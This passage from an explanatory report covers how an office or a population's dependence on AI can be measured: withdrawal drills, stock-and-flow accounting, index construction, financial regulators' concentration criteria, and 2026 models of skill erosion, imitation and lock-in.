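A drill meant to measure the lasting loss should continue until weekly output stops rising, which would take about three months at the claims office. If output recovers steadily, withdrawing AI from everyone for that long would cost 420,000 euros, but withdrawing it from a randomly chosen tenth of the clerks would cost about 42,000. Those clerks should handle a tenth of all claims, including a tenth of those that AI normally decides alone, so that the drill covers the work the office has delegated most completely.

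A separate, unannounced one-day drill for the whole office would test whether people can find the old forms and know which claims are urgent, but it would provide little evidence about the lasting loss.

The office should assign the clerks cases at random from the ordinary queue, because clerks who choose their own might avoid the ones they find hardest without AI, as METR's developers did. The cases should keep their normal deadlines so that clerks can't put them off until they have AI again. The office should also block every AI provider and check that the block works. Where a mistake could seriously hurt someone, as in a hospital, staff can work on past cases instead.

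The office should record the number of claims settled, the hours worked (including overtime) and any work that clerks postponed or dropped. Someone who doesn't know which clerks had AI should recheck a sample of the claims for errors. The office should then compare the changes with those among clerks who kept AI, and keep tracking both groups for a few weeks afterwards to see how much postponed work comes back.

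Even a careful drill differs from a real withdrawal. A small group that loses AI can ask colleagues who still have it for help, which makes the loss look smaller. But an office that knows its AI will return won't hire or retrain anyone, which makes the loss look larger than it would be after a full adjustment.

Managers should set the pass mark before the drill starts and base it on what the office must do in an emergency. They might require the office to reach 70 percent of normal output within a month, with an error rate no more than 2 points above normal and no more than five hours of overtime per person a week. If output recovers steadily, the claims office will be at 60 percent by then and will fail, even though it would reach 80 percent two months later. A drill group that reaches 73 percent with a margin of error of 6 points hasn't clearly passed, because the true figure for the office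 could be as low as 67 percent.

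## Combining the measurements into a running total

A drill gives the claims office another figure alongside its usage share, delegation rate, switching and exit costs, and clerks' test scores. The manager may want to know whether the office depends on AI more than it did a year ago, and a regulator who oversees hundreds of offices may want one score for each. It makes sense to add some of these figures together, but others measure different things or measure the same thing twice.

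### Flows and stocks

A flow is an amount per period, and a stock is an amount that exists at a given moment. A household's monthly overspending is a flow and its debt is a stock. In the claims office, the 3,000 cases that AI decides alone each month are a flow. The stock is the accumulated result: skills that clerks have lost, procedures that the office has rebuilt around the AI, and alternatives that have closed, such as an agency that used to supply experienced temporary staff.

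Dependence can grow while the delegation rate stays constant, so a rate that has stayed at 30 percent for three years doesn't show that dependence has stopped rising. Adding up the delegated cases doesn't measure dependence either. Three years at 3,000 cases a month comes to 108,000, but clerks who kept practising may have lost very little skill.

A simple equation connects the two. Let $D_t$ be the lasting withdrawal loss at the end of quarter $t$, in cases a month. During the quarter, AI decides $n_t$ cases, each of which adds an increment $k$ to the loss, while practice removes a fraction $\rho$ of the loss that was already there:

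$$D_t = D_{t-1} + k\,n_t - \rho\,D_{t-1}$$

Suppose the office starts with no dependence and immediately delegates 9,000 cases a quarter. Each delegated case adds 1/45 of a case to the monthly loss, so delegation adds 200 a quarter, and practice removes 10 percent. After a year, the office halves its delegation. Six months later, it also introduces practice days, which raise the fraction removed to 20 percent.

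| Quarter | Loss at start | Added | Removed | Loss at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 380 |
| 3 | 380 | 200 | 38 | 542 |
| 4 | 542 | 200 | 54 | 688 |
| 5 (half the delegation) | 688 | 100 | 69 | 719 |
| 6 | 719 | 100 | 72 | 747 |
| 7 (practice days as well) | 747 | 100 | 149 | 698 |
| 8 | 698 | 100 | 140 | 658 |

Dependence kept growing after the office halved delegation. The loss rose from 688 to 747 cases because the office was adding 100 a quarter and removing only about 70. A manager who tracked only the delegation rate would have thought the problem had halved. If the office had changed nothing, the loss would have levelled off at 200/0.1 = 2,000 cases, the same lasting loss as in the original example. It would have reached nearly 90 percent of that level after five years.

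The equation assumes that $k$ and $\rho$ are constant, so the loss always approaches a single level and can't have a threshold, which would require some kind of feedback. It also assumes that practice reduces every kind of dependence. Practice can restore the clerks' skills, but it won't bring back the temp agency. A fuller account would track skills, procedures and alternatives separately, each with its own rate of removal, which may be zero for alternatives that have closed.

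The rates are also hard to estimate. In the table, the loss grew by 180 cases in the second quarter and 162 in the third. If delegation is constant, only one pair of rates fits both figures, with 200 cases added and 10 percent removed each quarter. But this calculation depends on a difference of 18 cases, and a drill with a 6-point margin of error could be off by 600. The office would do better to measure dependence with an occasional drill and use its logs only to guess whether it is rising or falling between drills.

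### Averages, products and weakest links

Measuring dependence at a single moment also involves combining parts. Suppose every claim at another office goes through three steps: reading the documents, checking for fraud and calculating the payment. Without AI, the clerks could read documents and calculate payments at 90 percent of normal capacity, but could check for fraud at only 10 percent. Because no claim gets paid without a fraud check, an office that normally settles 10,000 claims a month would settle 1,000. The fraud check therefore limits the whole process to 10 percent of normal capacity, even though the average across the three steps is 63 percent.

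The average would be correct if the three figures belonged to three branches that each handled a third of the claims. Two branches would work almost as usual, the third would nearly stop, and the company as a whole would settle 63 percent of the claims.

Multiplying the three figures gives 8.1 percent, which is correct if each figure is the share of claims that clerks can get through that step and if failures at different steps are unrelated. Of 1,000 claims, 900 would pass the first step, 90 the second and 81 the third. If the claims that fail the first or third step would also fail the second, 100 get through and the weakest-link rule is correct again.

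Relying on an average can also lead managers to spend money in the wrong place. If the office trained its clerks until they could read documents and calculate payments at full capacity, the average would rise to 70 percent, but the office would still settle 1,000 claims. The weakest-link rule, though, can give too low an estimate, because managers could move clerks from reading documents to checking for fraud, or pay small claims without a check and accept some losses. A drill would reveal these adjustments.

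Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, use multiplication in an index of how vulnerable AI developers are to losing what they need to build models. They consider five inputs: computing, data, talent, capital and energy. Their reasoning comes from the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A company with plenty of electricity and no chips can't train a model. If $F_i$ is the capacity of input $i$'s supply chain to sustain production, from 0 to 1, the index is

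$$V = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{5} F_i^{\alpha_i}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i = 1.$$

For six leading developers, the index came to 0.82, where 1 is the most vulnerable. Energy (0.90) and computing (0.85) contributed most.

The exponents $\alpha_i$ are weights, and they make a low input reduce the result much less than it would in a plain product. With equal weights, the three steps of the claims process would give $(0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1)^{1/3}$, or 43 percent, more than four times what the office could actually do. The formula gives the same answer as the weakest link only if all the inputs are equal or one of them is zero. Pirrone and colleagues also use ordinary averages within each input, because they argue that the components can partly replace one another. This is doubtful for computing, where they average the concentration of chip factories with the concentration of chip designers,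 because a developer needs both a design and a factory.

### Double counting, weights and gaps

The claims office's exit cost over the first year was 1,140,000 euros, all of it lost output. Adding a year of withdrawal losses to that figure would count the same unsettled claims twice. The usage share and the delegation rate overlap too, because every case that AI decides alone is also a case in which the office uses AI.

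The choice of weights can reverse a ranking even when the measurements don't overlap. Suppose one office delegates 60 percent of its cases and would permanently lose 20 percent of its output without AI, while another delegates 30 percent and would lose 45 percent. With equal weights, the first office scores 40 and the second 37.5. If the loss counts twice as much as delegation, the first scores 33 and the second 40. No amount of data can determine the right weights for a mixture like this. But dependence is the permanent loss of output without AI, so the second office is more dependent, and including the delegation rate obscured that.

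When the parts share a unit and refer to the same event, prices can serve as the weights. The office can add the wages of replacement staff to the value of the claims it still can't settle, since both are measured in euros a month and result from losing the AI.

Missing data can make an office look safe. If the office with the weak fraud check had never tested that step, it would average the other two and report 90 percent, when it could actually run at anywhere from 0 to 90 percent. Pirrone and colleagues instead assume the maximum vulnerability when a developer's revenue is missing from one of their components, the cost of training a model relative to AI revenue. This is cautious, but it gives a company with missing revenue data the same score as one whose training costs exceed its revenue, so readers need to know which scores come from measurements.

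An average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose an office has 80 veterans who would keep up 90 percent of their output without AI and 20 recruits who would keep up 15 percent. The average is 75 percent, although nobody in the office would be at that level. A national average could likewise hide how heavily some people rely on AI to read official letters in a language they don't speak. Reporting the result for each group, especially the worst-off, avoids this problem and takes little extra work.

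### Many users of one model

Suppose 100 offices each lose their AI one day in every hundred. If they all use different models and the failures are unrelated, about one office is down on a typical day, and the chance that ten or more are down together is less than one in ten million. If they all use the same model, they all go down together one day in a hundred. Each office loses the same number of days on average in both cases, but when the offices share a model, none can turn to its neighbours for help during an outage, so each lost day does more damage.

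Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Four equal suppliers give 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and a monopoly gives 1. The result depends on which market we measure. If the 100 offices buy their software in equal shares from four companies, but all four products run on one developer's model, the index is 0.25 for software and 1 for models.

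The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) therefore suggests counting how many institutions use each of the common pre-trained models, and how much of the other software they buy relies on AI. The Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, is also concerned that institutions using the same model might make the same trades at the same time. It found little evidence so far that AI affects markets in this way, though it cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and the variability of returns.

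When British regulators asked financial firms to name their main AI model providers, the top three received 18 percent of the mentions in 2022 and 44 percent in 2024, according to the Financial Stability Board. These are shares of mentions, not of work done. Firms also rated only about 16 percent of their third-party AI uses as highly material, so in 2024 a shared failure would have hit mostly minor tasks. Two more years of rapid adoption may have changed both figures.

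### How financial regulators combine indicators

Regulators have turned indicators like these into decisions for years, first about banks and more recently about technology companies.

| Scheme | What it counts | How it combines | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel score | A bank's share of global activity, on 13 indicators | Weighted average | 130 out of 10,000 |
| EU criteria under DORA | Firms and assets that rely on a provider, and how hard it is to replace | Every first-step test, then judgement | 10 percent in the main tests |
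| Financial Stability Board | Reliance on outside AI in finance | Left as a table | None |

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the first scheme. The Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, scores how much a bank's failure would damage the world economy, regardless of how likely the failure is. Five categories each make up 20 percent of the score: size, cross-border activity, links to other financial institutions, complexity, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. For each indicator in a category, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300. Banks with an overall score above 130 must hold extra capital, and the requirement rises with each additional 100 points.

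The score has some of the problems described above. A loan to a foreign bank counts towards size, links with other institutions and cross-border activity. Averaging can also hide a bank that is hard to replace, and a cap on the replacement category makes this worse. The Basel Committee capped that category at 500 points because it found that the category had more influence than intended on banks that dominate payments, custody of assets and underwriting. An imaginary bank with 20 percent of the world total on every indicator in that category, and 0.3 percent on everything else, would score 424 without the cap, far above the cut-off. With the cap it would score 124 and stay off the list, unless supervisors used their power to add it.

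A score built from shares also can't serve as a running total. If every bank doubled its activity, no bank's score would change. Likewise, an index of AI providers' market shares would stay flat even if the economy became twice as dependent on them.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, lets regulators designate technology companies as critical to finance and supervise them directly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets the tests for designation. At least 10 percent of the firms in some category, such as banks or insurers, must use the provider for critical or important functions, and those firms must hold at least 10 percent of the category's assets. The provider must also serve at least one bank of global systemic importance or three institutions of national systemic importance. Finally, at least 10 percent of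 the firms in some category must either have no adequate alternative or find it highly difficult to move. Regulators then assess providers that pass every test on factors that are harder to quantify, including how badly an interruption would affect their customers.

Because the shares are calculated by category, an average for all of finance can't hide heavy reliance among insurers. A high result on one test can't compensate for a low one on another. The drawback is that a provider used by 9 percent of insurers would fail in that category even if none of them could replace it. The replacement test is stricter than it looks because its denominator is every firm in the category, not just the provider's customers. A provider that serves exactly 10 percent of insurers passes only if none of those customers can replace it, while one that serves 40 percent passes if a quarter of its customers can't.

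ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) that regulators made the first designations on 18 November 2025, using registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. The 19 companies include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Officials indicated in December 2026 that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. A developer might qualify even if few banks have a contract with it, because the European Commission included subcontractors in the assessment.

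### Cut-offs as administrative choices

When a bank's score goes from 129 to 131, its capital requirement changes because regulators needed a line somewhere, but nothing happens to the financial system. The Basel Committee fixed its cut-off and steps at the end of 2012 and still applied them to data from the end of 2024. It reviews the method every three years, and supervisors can overrule the score in exceptional cases. The scale is also a matter of convenience. The maximum was originally 5, and the Committee changed it to 10,000 to make scores more intuitive, according to a Bank for International Settlements notice. On the old scale, the cut-off would be 0.065. Officials also set DORA's 10 percent threshold, and a provider with 11 percent of insurers hasn't passed a point of no return.

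An administrative cut-off can still be useful because companies can anticipate it and outsiders can check how officials applied it. In November 2025, the Basel Committee (2025) published each bank's indicators along with the totals used to calculate the scores. A company that sets its own limit for dependence on AI could do the same, and say who chose the limit and why. But a score just below the limit wouldn't be evidence that the company could still go back to working without AI.

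### When to keep the table

The Financial Stability Board lists possible indicators under five headings: relationships with outside suppliers, how critical the services are, concentration, how easily firms could replace a service, and the systemic importance of the firms that use it. The indicators include estimates of the cost and time of switching, and the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI. The Board does not assign weights to the indicators, combine them into a total score or set a cut-off.

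This restraint suits the available data. Fewer than half of the authorities the Board surveyed collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. Some firms classify a purchased model they have modified as third-party, while others classify it as their own. The Board also saw little sign that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could replace their AI services. An index built on these data would therefore be weakest in measuring ease of replacement, the component closest to dependence.

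A single score is worth its drawbacks when a rule has to depend on it, as bank capital rules do. The claims office has no such rule, and its manager would learn less from a combined score than from the separate measurements, because a high switching cost calls for a second provider, while poor results on unaided tests call for practice. The manager needs a short table showing the flow of delegated cases, the lasting loss measured in the latest drill, the two costs, and the weakest step and weakest group, each with its date and margin of error.

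Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a broader index of how AI shifts power between technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. For each pair of these groups, it would describe the resources one side has, how it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can influence and by how much, and the costs to both. They warn against reducing power to one number and want to publish detailed profiles alongside any summary. The index has no scores yet. To choose the indicators, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's. Agreement among experts would make the choice of indicators less arbitrary, but it wouldn't show that the resulting index tracks power. One check would be to compare the index with what suppliers actually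 extract from their customers.

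## How skill loss and imitation can make dependence hard to reverse

The claims office's running total could only level off, because it left out feedback, where dependence leads to more dependence. Skill loss can create this feedback. People who use AI practise less and get worse at working without it, which makes AI more attractive even if it hasn't improved. In 2026, researchers published several mathematical models of when this feedback makes dependence hard to reverse.

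### A population that copies whoever earns more

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, imagine a large population whose members all do the same kind of task, either with AI or without it. A fully skilled person working alone earns 1, and someone with skill $s$, between 0 and 1, earns $s$. Everyone who uses AI earns

$$b - cx,$$

where $b$ is the benefit of AI, $x$ is the usage share and $c$ is the strength of crowding. Crowding means that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce it, because their results look alike. An illustrator can charge more for an AI-assisted picture when few competitors are selling similar ones.

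Skill depends on practice, so it rises towards 1 at a rate $\varepsilon$ while people work alone and falls towards 0 at the same rate while they use AI.

People choose how to work by copying each other. Each person occasionally compares earnings with someone picked at random, and the more that person earns relative to them, the more likely they are to switch to that person's way of working. They don't consider whether it would suit them. A long-time AI user who copies an expert gives up AI but doesn't acquire the expert's skill. A few people also switch at random.

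Together, these rules make the usage share change at the rate

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\,[\,b - cx - s\,] + m(1-2x).$$

The square bracket is the difference between what AI users and other people earn. For now, $s$ is the average skill of the whole population. The factor $x(1-x)$ appears because copying can change the usage share only when an AI user is compared with a non-user. The last term is random switching at rate $m$, which pulls the usage share towards one half.

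### Why skill loss must outweigh crowding

If the usage share stays at $x$ for long enough, average skill settles at $1 - x$. With 80 percent of people using AI, for example, it ends up at 0.2. Putting $1 - x$ in place of $s$ gives AI's earnings advantage:

$$b - cx - (1 - x) = b - 1 + (1 - c)\,x$$

Each additional user lowers average skill, which makes working alone less rewarding, and crowds AI-assisted work, which makes that less rewarding too. If $c$ is below 1, the loss of skill has the larger effect, so AI's advantage over working alone grows as more people use it.

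Suppose $b$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.25. If 20 percent of people use AI, they earn 0.25 less than non-users, so people copy the non-users and AI use declines. If 80 percent use it, they earn 0.2 more than non-users and AI use grows. The tipping point is at 53 percent. The same AI, at the same price, can therefore end up with almost no users or with almost everyone using it, depending on the share of people who used it at the start.

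If we ignore random switching, a population without AI is stable if $b$ is below 1, because a lone AI user would earn less than the experts. A population in which everyone uses AI is stable if $b$ is above $c$, because AI users then earn something, while people who have lost all their skill would earn nothing without AI. Both populations can be stable only if $c < b < 1$, which requires $c$ to be below 1, meaning that skill loss must outweigh crowding.

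If crowding is stronger, the population is never bistable. With $c$ at 1.2 and $b$ at 1.1, AI's advantage is $0.1 - 0.2x$, which shrinks as use spreads and reaches zero at a usage share of 50 percent. The population settles at that share from any starting point. A small change in the benefit shifts the share slightly, and the share returns to 50 percent if the benefit returns to its original value.

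Random switching makes the condition slightly stricter. Setting $\dot{x}$ to zero and writing $\Gamma$ for $1 - c$ gives the benefit at which each usage share can persist:

$$b = 1 - \Gamma x + m\,\frac{2x-1}{x(1-x)}$$

When this curve rises with $x$, the state is stable. When it falls, the state is a tipping point. For the population to be bistable, the curve must therefore fall somewhere. Its slope is

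$$-\Gamma + m\left[\frac{1}{x^2} + \frac{1}{(1-x)^2}\right],$$

and the bracket is smallest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 8. The population can therefore be bistable only if $\Gamma$ is greater than $8m$. In the main example of Frigerio and colleagues, $\Gamma$ is 0.75 and $8m$ is only 0.016.

The simple rule applies when crowding grows in proportion to the usage share. If crowding hardly matters until AI use is widespread, a population can tip from almost no use to partial use even when $c$ is 1 or more. If crowding grows quickly at first and then levels off, a population can tip from partial to nearly complete use.

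### The hysteresis loop

Suppose AI improves slowly from a low benefit. In the main example, few people use it until the benefit reaches about 0.93, the threshold of adoption. Then nearly everyone switches, and average skill collapses. If the benefit later falls to 0.9, or even 0.5, most people still use AI because they have too little skill to earn as much alone. They go back to working without AI only when the benefit falls to about 0.33, the threshold of return.

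Between the two thresholds, a population that relies on AI can be much worse off than one that doesn't. At a benefit of 0.6, each person in a population of AI users earns only 0.35 after crowding, while each person in a population of experts would earn 1.

These figures assume that people who work alone have only average skill. But they are the ones getting the practice, so they should be better than average. How much better depends on how long people stick with one way of working. Let $r$ be the rate at which skill adapts divided by the rate at which people switch. If people switch back and forth before their skill can change much, $r$ is small and everyone has similar skill. If they stick with their choice for a long time, $r$ is large and the two groups grow apart. The average skill of people working alone is then about

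$$s_h = 1 - \frac{x}{1+r}.$$

When 80 percent of people use AI and $r$ is 1, those still working alone have an average skill of 0.6, while the population's average is 0.2. An AI user looking for a better way to work sees them earning 0.6 and may well copy them.

This weakens the feedback from $1 - c$ to $1/(1+r) - c$, or from 0.75 to 0.25 in the example. The adoption threshold rises only from 0.93 to 0.96, but the return threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.79, so the loop is less than a third as wide. Simulations of 4,000 people, each with their own skill, closely matched this prediction. The loop disappears when $r$ reaches about 2.8.

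A wider skill gap makes it easier for a population to return from dependence but also leaves it more divided. Frigerio and colleagues compared populations that all had a usage share of about 40 percent and an average skill of about 0.6. Nearly everyone's skill was close to 0.6 when people switched often, but most people had either nearly full skill or almost none when they switched rarely.

The model also implies that making AI's output more varied would make widespread use harder to reverse, because it would reduce the crowding that holds AI use back. Reducing $c$ from 0.25 to 0.10 barely changes the threshold of adoption, but it lowers the threshold of return from 0.79 to 0.65.

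### What one person needs in order to start a return

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) analyses a closely related model and derives both thresholds by asking whether one person who breaks with the majority will attract followers. The main case has no crowding and almost no random switching.

In a population of experts who each earn 1, a lone AI user earns $b$. Others will tend to copy that user only if $b$ is above 1. This adoption threshold does not depend on how fast people learn or forget.

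A holdout is a lone person in a population of AI users who tries to work without AI. Holdouts start with no skill, and after time $t$ their skill is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the relearning rate. They may go back to AI at any moment. The population returns to working without AI only if each holdout converts, on average, more than one AI user before giving up. When a holdout and an AI user earn the same, each is equally likely to copy the other, so a holdout converts more than one person only if their skill, averaged over the whole attempt, is greater than $b$.

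That average is easy to calculate if holdouts give up at a constant rate $k$:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\int_0^\infty (1-e^{-\lambda t})\,e^{-kt}\,dt}{\int_0^\infty e^{-kt}\,dt} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + k}$$

In the main case, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $k$ is about 0.5, so the simple formula gives a threshold of return of 0.29. The exact figure is 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts give up first, leaving a group that is slightly more skilled than the formula implies. Lambiotte checked this by placing 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users. The holdouts' chance of winning over the population fell to zero as the benefit rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

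The erosion rate doesn't appear in the formula because holdouts start with no skill, however quickly they lost it. Quadrupling the erosion rate leaves the threshold of return unchanged, while doubling the relearning rate raises it to 0.49. With crowding, the threshold rises by $c$. With the earlier example's values of $c = 0.25$ and $r = 1$, the simple formula gives $0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75$. Random switching accounts for most of the difference between this and 0.79, so the two models agree closely.

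Helping holdouts persist has the same effect as helping them learn faster. Suppose practice closes half of any skill gap in ten weeks. The simple formula then gives a threshold of return of 0.26 if people who try to work without AI last five weeks on average, and 0.58 if they last 20 weeks.

Other versions of Lambiotte's model move both thresholds:

| Version | Threshold of adoption | Threshold of return |
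|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1 | 0.32 |
| Relearning twice as fast | 1 | 0.49 |
| Some random switching | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Some random switching and crowding | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Random switching brings the thresholds closer together because it keeps producing dissenters. Together, these dissenters can tip a population before conditions would allow a single dissenter to do so.

### Erosion and temporary advantages

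The erosion rate matters between the two thresholds, where it determines how easily a population tips. At a benefit of 0.6, and with skills that have had time to adjust, the tipping point is at a usage share of 71 percent if skill erodes slowly, 59 percent in the main case and 48 percent if it erodes quickly. (The slow rate is half the main one and the fast rate is double.)

When skill erodes faster, a shorter temporary advantage can also lock a population into using AI. Lambiotte simulated a population of 10,000 in which few people used AI and its benefit was 0.6. The benefit then rose temporarily to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, before returning to 0.6. Some people switched at random, so there were always a few AI users to copy. When the advantage lasted 15 time units, the population went back to working without AI every time. At 16 units, 30 percent of the simulated populations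 stayed with AI, and at 17 units, all of them did. Lock-in took about 37 units when skill eroded at a quarter of the speed and about 11 units when it eroded four times as fast.

A time unit here is the average time between one person's decisions about whether to use AI. If people reconsider once a week, 16 units is about four months. In Klemperer's theory, generous introductory prices tie customers to one provider. Lambiotte's model gives another reason to be wary of them, because a cheap period can make it harder to give up AI altogether, even if many providers compete.

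The population can also be slow to react. The usage share passed one half at a benefit of 0.86 when the benefit rose very slowly, but only at 1.11, well above the adoption threshold, when it rose about 30 times as fast. Low usage during rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that a population is still below the threshold.

The lock-in in these models depends on people being short-sighted. In the main case, at a benefit of 0.6, a person with no skill who gave up AI would earn more than an AI user after about five weeks, if a time unit is a week, and would make up the income lost while relearning after about 11 weeks. But the average attempt lasts less than two weeks, because people who give up AI compare their current earnings with those of AI users. People who could look ahead and afford to wait would stop using AI. An employer could also pay clerks their usual wage while they relearned.

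In this kind of lock-in, the immediate and lasting losses from withdrawing AI are very different. If AI disappeared from this population, everyone's earnings would drop from 0.6 to almost nothing, so the immediate withdrawal loss would be nearly total. But once people had relearned the work they would earn 1, so the lasting withdrawal loss would be negative. A one-day drill would suggest that the population couldn't do without AI, but a drill that continued until output stopped rising would show that it was better off without it. If the benefit were above 1, people would be worse off without AI even after relearning.

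### The same averages can lead to opposite outcomes

Lambiotte shows that a regulator can't always predict a population's future AI use from its current usage share and average unaided skill. In one set of simulations, every population started with 70 percent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6, and the benefit of AI was 0.6. Some populations ended with everyone using AI, and others with nobody using it.

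The model's prediction depends on who has the skill, even when average skill is the same. Consider a profession of 10,000 people, of whom 7,000 use AI. Suppose 6,000 are fully skilled and the other 4,000 have no skill, so average skill is 0.6. If all 3,000 non-users and 3,000 of the AI users are skilled, the model predicts a return to working without AI. If only 900 non-users and 5,100 AI users are skilled, it predicts that everyone will end up using AI. The dividing line is at about 2,000 skilled non-users.

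Skilled people who work without AI earn well and attract imitators, but those who use AI earn no more than other AI users, so nobody can see the advantage of their skill, and that skill is eroding. Their skill still helps, because those who go back to working without AI can earn a good income straight away. In this example, a unit of skill influences the outcome about three times as much if the person who has it doesn't use AI.

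The best cut-off based on average skill predicted 86 percent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 71 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. A calculation that tracked the average skill of each group, and how much skill varied among non-users, predicted 97 percent correctly. The variation matters because the least skilled non-users take up AI first, which raises the average skill of those who remain.

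Anyone testing unaided skill should therefore record whether each person currently works with AI. Reporting the average score for each group, and the spread of scores among non-users, then takes almost no extra work. If most of a profession's skilled members have started using AI, the profession may be close to the point where dependence becomes hard to reverse, even if its average score has held steady.

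### Other ways a trap can form

AI use might weaken human relationships as well as skills. In *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance*, Wang models people who turn to AI for advice and emotional support, and whose relationships with other people weaken as a result. Weaker relationships draw more people to AI and make it harder for dependent users to stop. In the main example, each new user in a population with healthy relationships draws in an average of 0.85 others before stopping, so a small amount of AI use dies out. But after a large shock, the population can settle into a stable state where 48 percent of people are dependent on AI and another 26 percent use it casually.

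Wang also shows that this trap cannot occur if each new user would draw in no more than one other person, even after human relationships had broken down completely. In the example, each would draw in about 13. Contact between groups adds a separate risk. When Wang linked 30 groups that would each have recovered alone, the number of people each new user drew in rose from 0.85 to 1.13, enough for even a small amount of use to spread.

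Dependence can become hard to reverse for a single person, even with no one to imitate. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) describes people handing more of a task to a tool as their own competence drops, with the temptation rising steeply once competence falls below a certain level. This steep rise creates two stable states, competence and dependence. When the tool's availability is 60 percent of the maximum, someone who learned the task first would stay competent, while someone who never learned it would become dependent. Prior learning protects people only if the tool is transparent enough for them to work out how it does the task, as with a map but not with satellite navigation. Krakauer rates the evidence for the two stable states as moderate and indirect.

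In *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), which also leaves out imitation, workers decide individually how much to delegate to AI, and their skills grow with practice and fade without it. According to Frigerio and colleagues, the paper shows that workers can end up with very different skills if AI is a close enough substitute for their own work.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) propose a theory of "knowledge collapse", in which the knowledge a whole society shares declines. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) explains and criticises this theory. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. If AI solves the case, the patient still benefits, but general knowledge gains nothing. General knowledge then declines, which makes both human effort and the AI's advice less useful. Beyond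 some level of accuracy, further improvements in AI could leave society worse off.

In the simplified version by Kallel and El Louadi, the stock of general knowledge $G$ is steady when what people add each year equals what becomes outdated:

$$\delta G = \lambda_G\, e(a, G)$$

Here $\delta$ is the fraction of general knowledge $G$ that becomes outdated, $e$ is human effort, $a$ is the AI's accuracy and $\lambda_G$ is how much each unit of effort adds to $G$. If effort depended only on the AI's accuracy, there would be one steady level of knowledge, and it would decline smoothly as AI improved. A threshold can appear only if effort also depends on $G$. When general knowledge is scarce, effort achieves less, so people put in less effort and knowledge becomes scarcer still. Two stable levels are possible if this effect is strong and people cut their effort sharply as AI improves.

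Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort, and that doctors and engineers have professional reasons to keep thinking. They also dispute the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, citing the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. This second objection is stronger, because if AI adds enough, general knowledge can grow as AI improves, and the threshold may disappear. Some evidence suggests that people share less of their reasoning. Questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms, though the same reasoning may have moved into private chats.

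### Which assumptions produce a threshold

An abrupt change isn't necessarily hard to reverse. If people in Lambiotte's main case never lost any skill, they would all adopt AI when its benefit rose above 1 and abandon it when the benefit fell below 1. Copying alone can therefore produce a sudden jump, but hysteresis appears when AI use also changes what people can earn without it.

Several changes to the assumptions make the transition more gradual or easier to undo. Strong crowding that grows in proportion to use produces a stable mix of users and non-users. If skill also improves the results people get from AI, the thresholds move closer together. In one of Lambiotte's examples, the gap between them shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 when skill raised AI users' earnings 40 percent as much as it raised earnings from unaided work. Both population models also assume that people are alike and can copy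 anyone. In a real profession, some people would find AI worthwhile much sooner than others, which could spread a jump in use over years.

The effect of a tool that keeps its users engaged also depends on whether it slows the loss of skill or stops it at a higher level. Lambiotte expects slower erosion to leave both thresholds unchanged and only to increase how long a temporary advantage must last to cause lock-in. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, AI users can keep a minimum level of skill, and a high enough minimum removes the bistability. With $r$ at 1 and $c$ at 0.25, a minimum of about 47 percent of full skill would be enough. Distinguishing slower loss from a higher minimum would require repeated follow-up tests.

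Dependence could also be harder to reverse in real populations than in these models. In both, anyone who practises can regain full skill, however long they have relied on AI. Neither model includes people retiring or schools closing their training courses. *The enrichment paradox*, by contrast, includes irreversible dependence.

Neither of the two main models is calibrated to data. Their parameters were chosen to show how the mechanism works, so the thresholds of 0.93 and 0.32 aren't estimates for any real profession. Existing research can supply some of the missing values. For example, Krakauer cites a review of 53 studies in which skill fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. That figure measures how fast skill erodes, but the threshold of return depends on relearning, which studies of AI and skill have barely measured.

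A single round of testing could check part of the theory without knowing any of these rates. According to Frigerio and colleagues, if AI users' skill tends towards zero, the variance of skill should equal $x(1-x)$ times the gap between the two groups' average skill once a population reaches a steady state. Suppose that 40 percent of a profession uses AI ($x = 0.4$), and that non-users average 0.8 on an unaided test while AI users average 0.3. The variance should be $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.12$, a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the measured standard deviation were only 0.25, either skills would still be changing or the model would be wrong about how people gain and lose them.

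## Finding out whether a threshold is near

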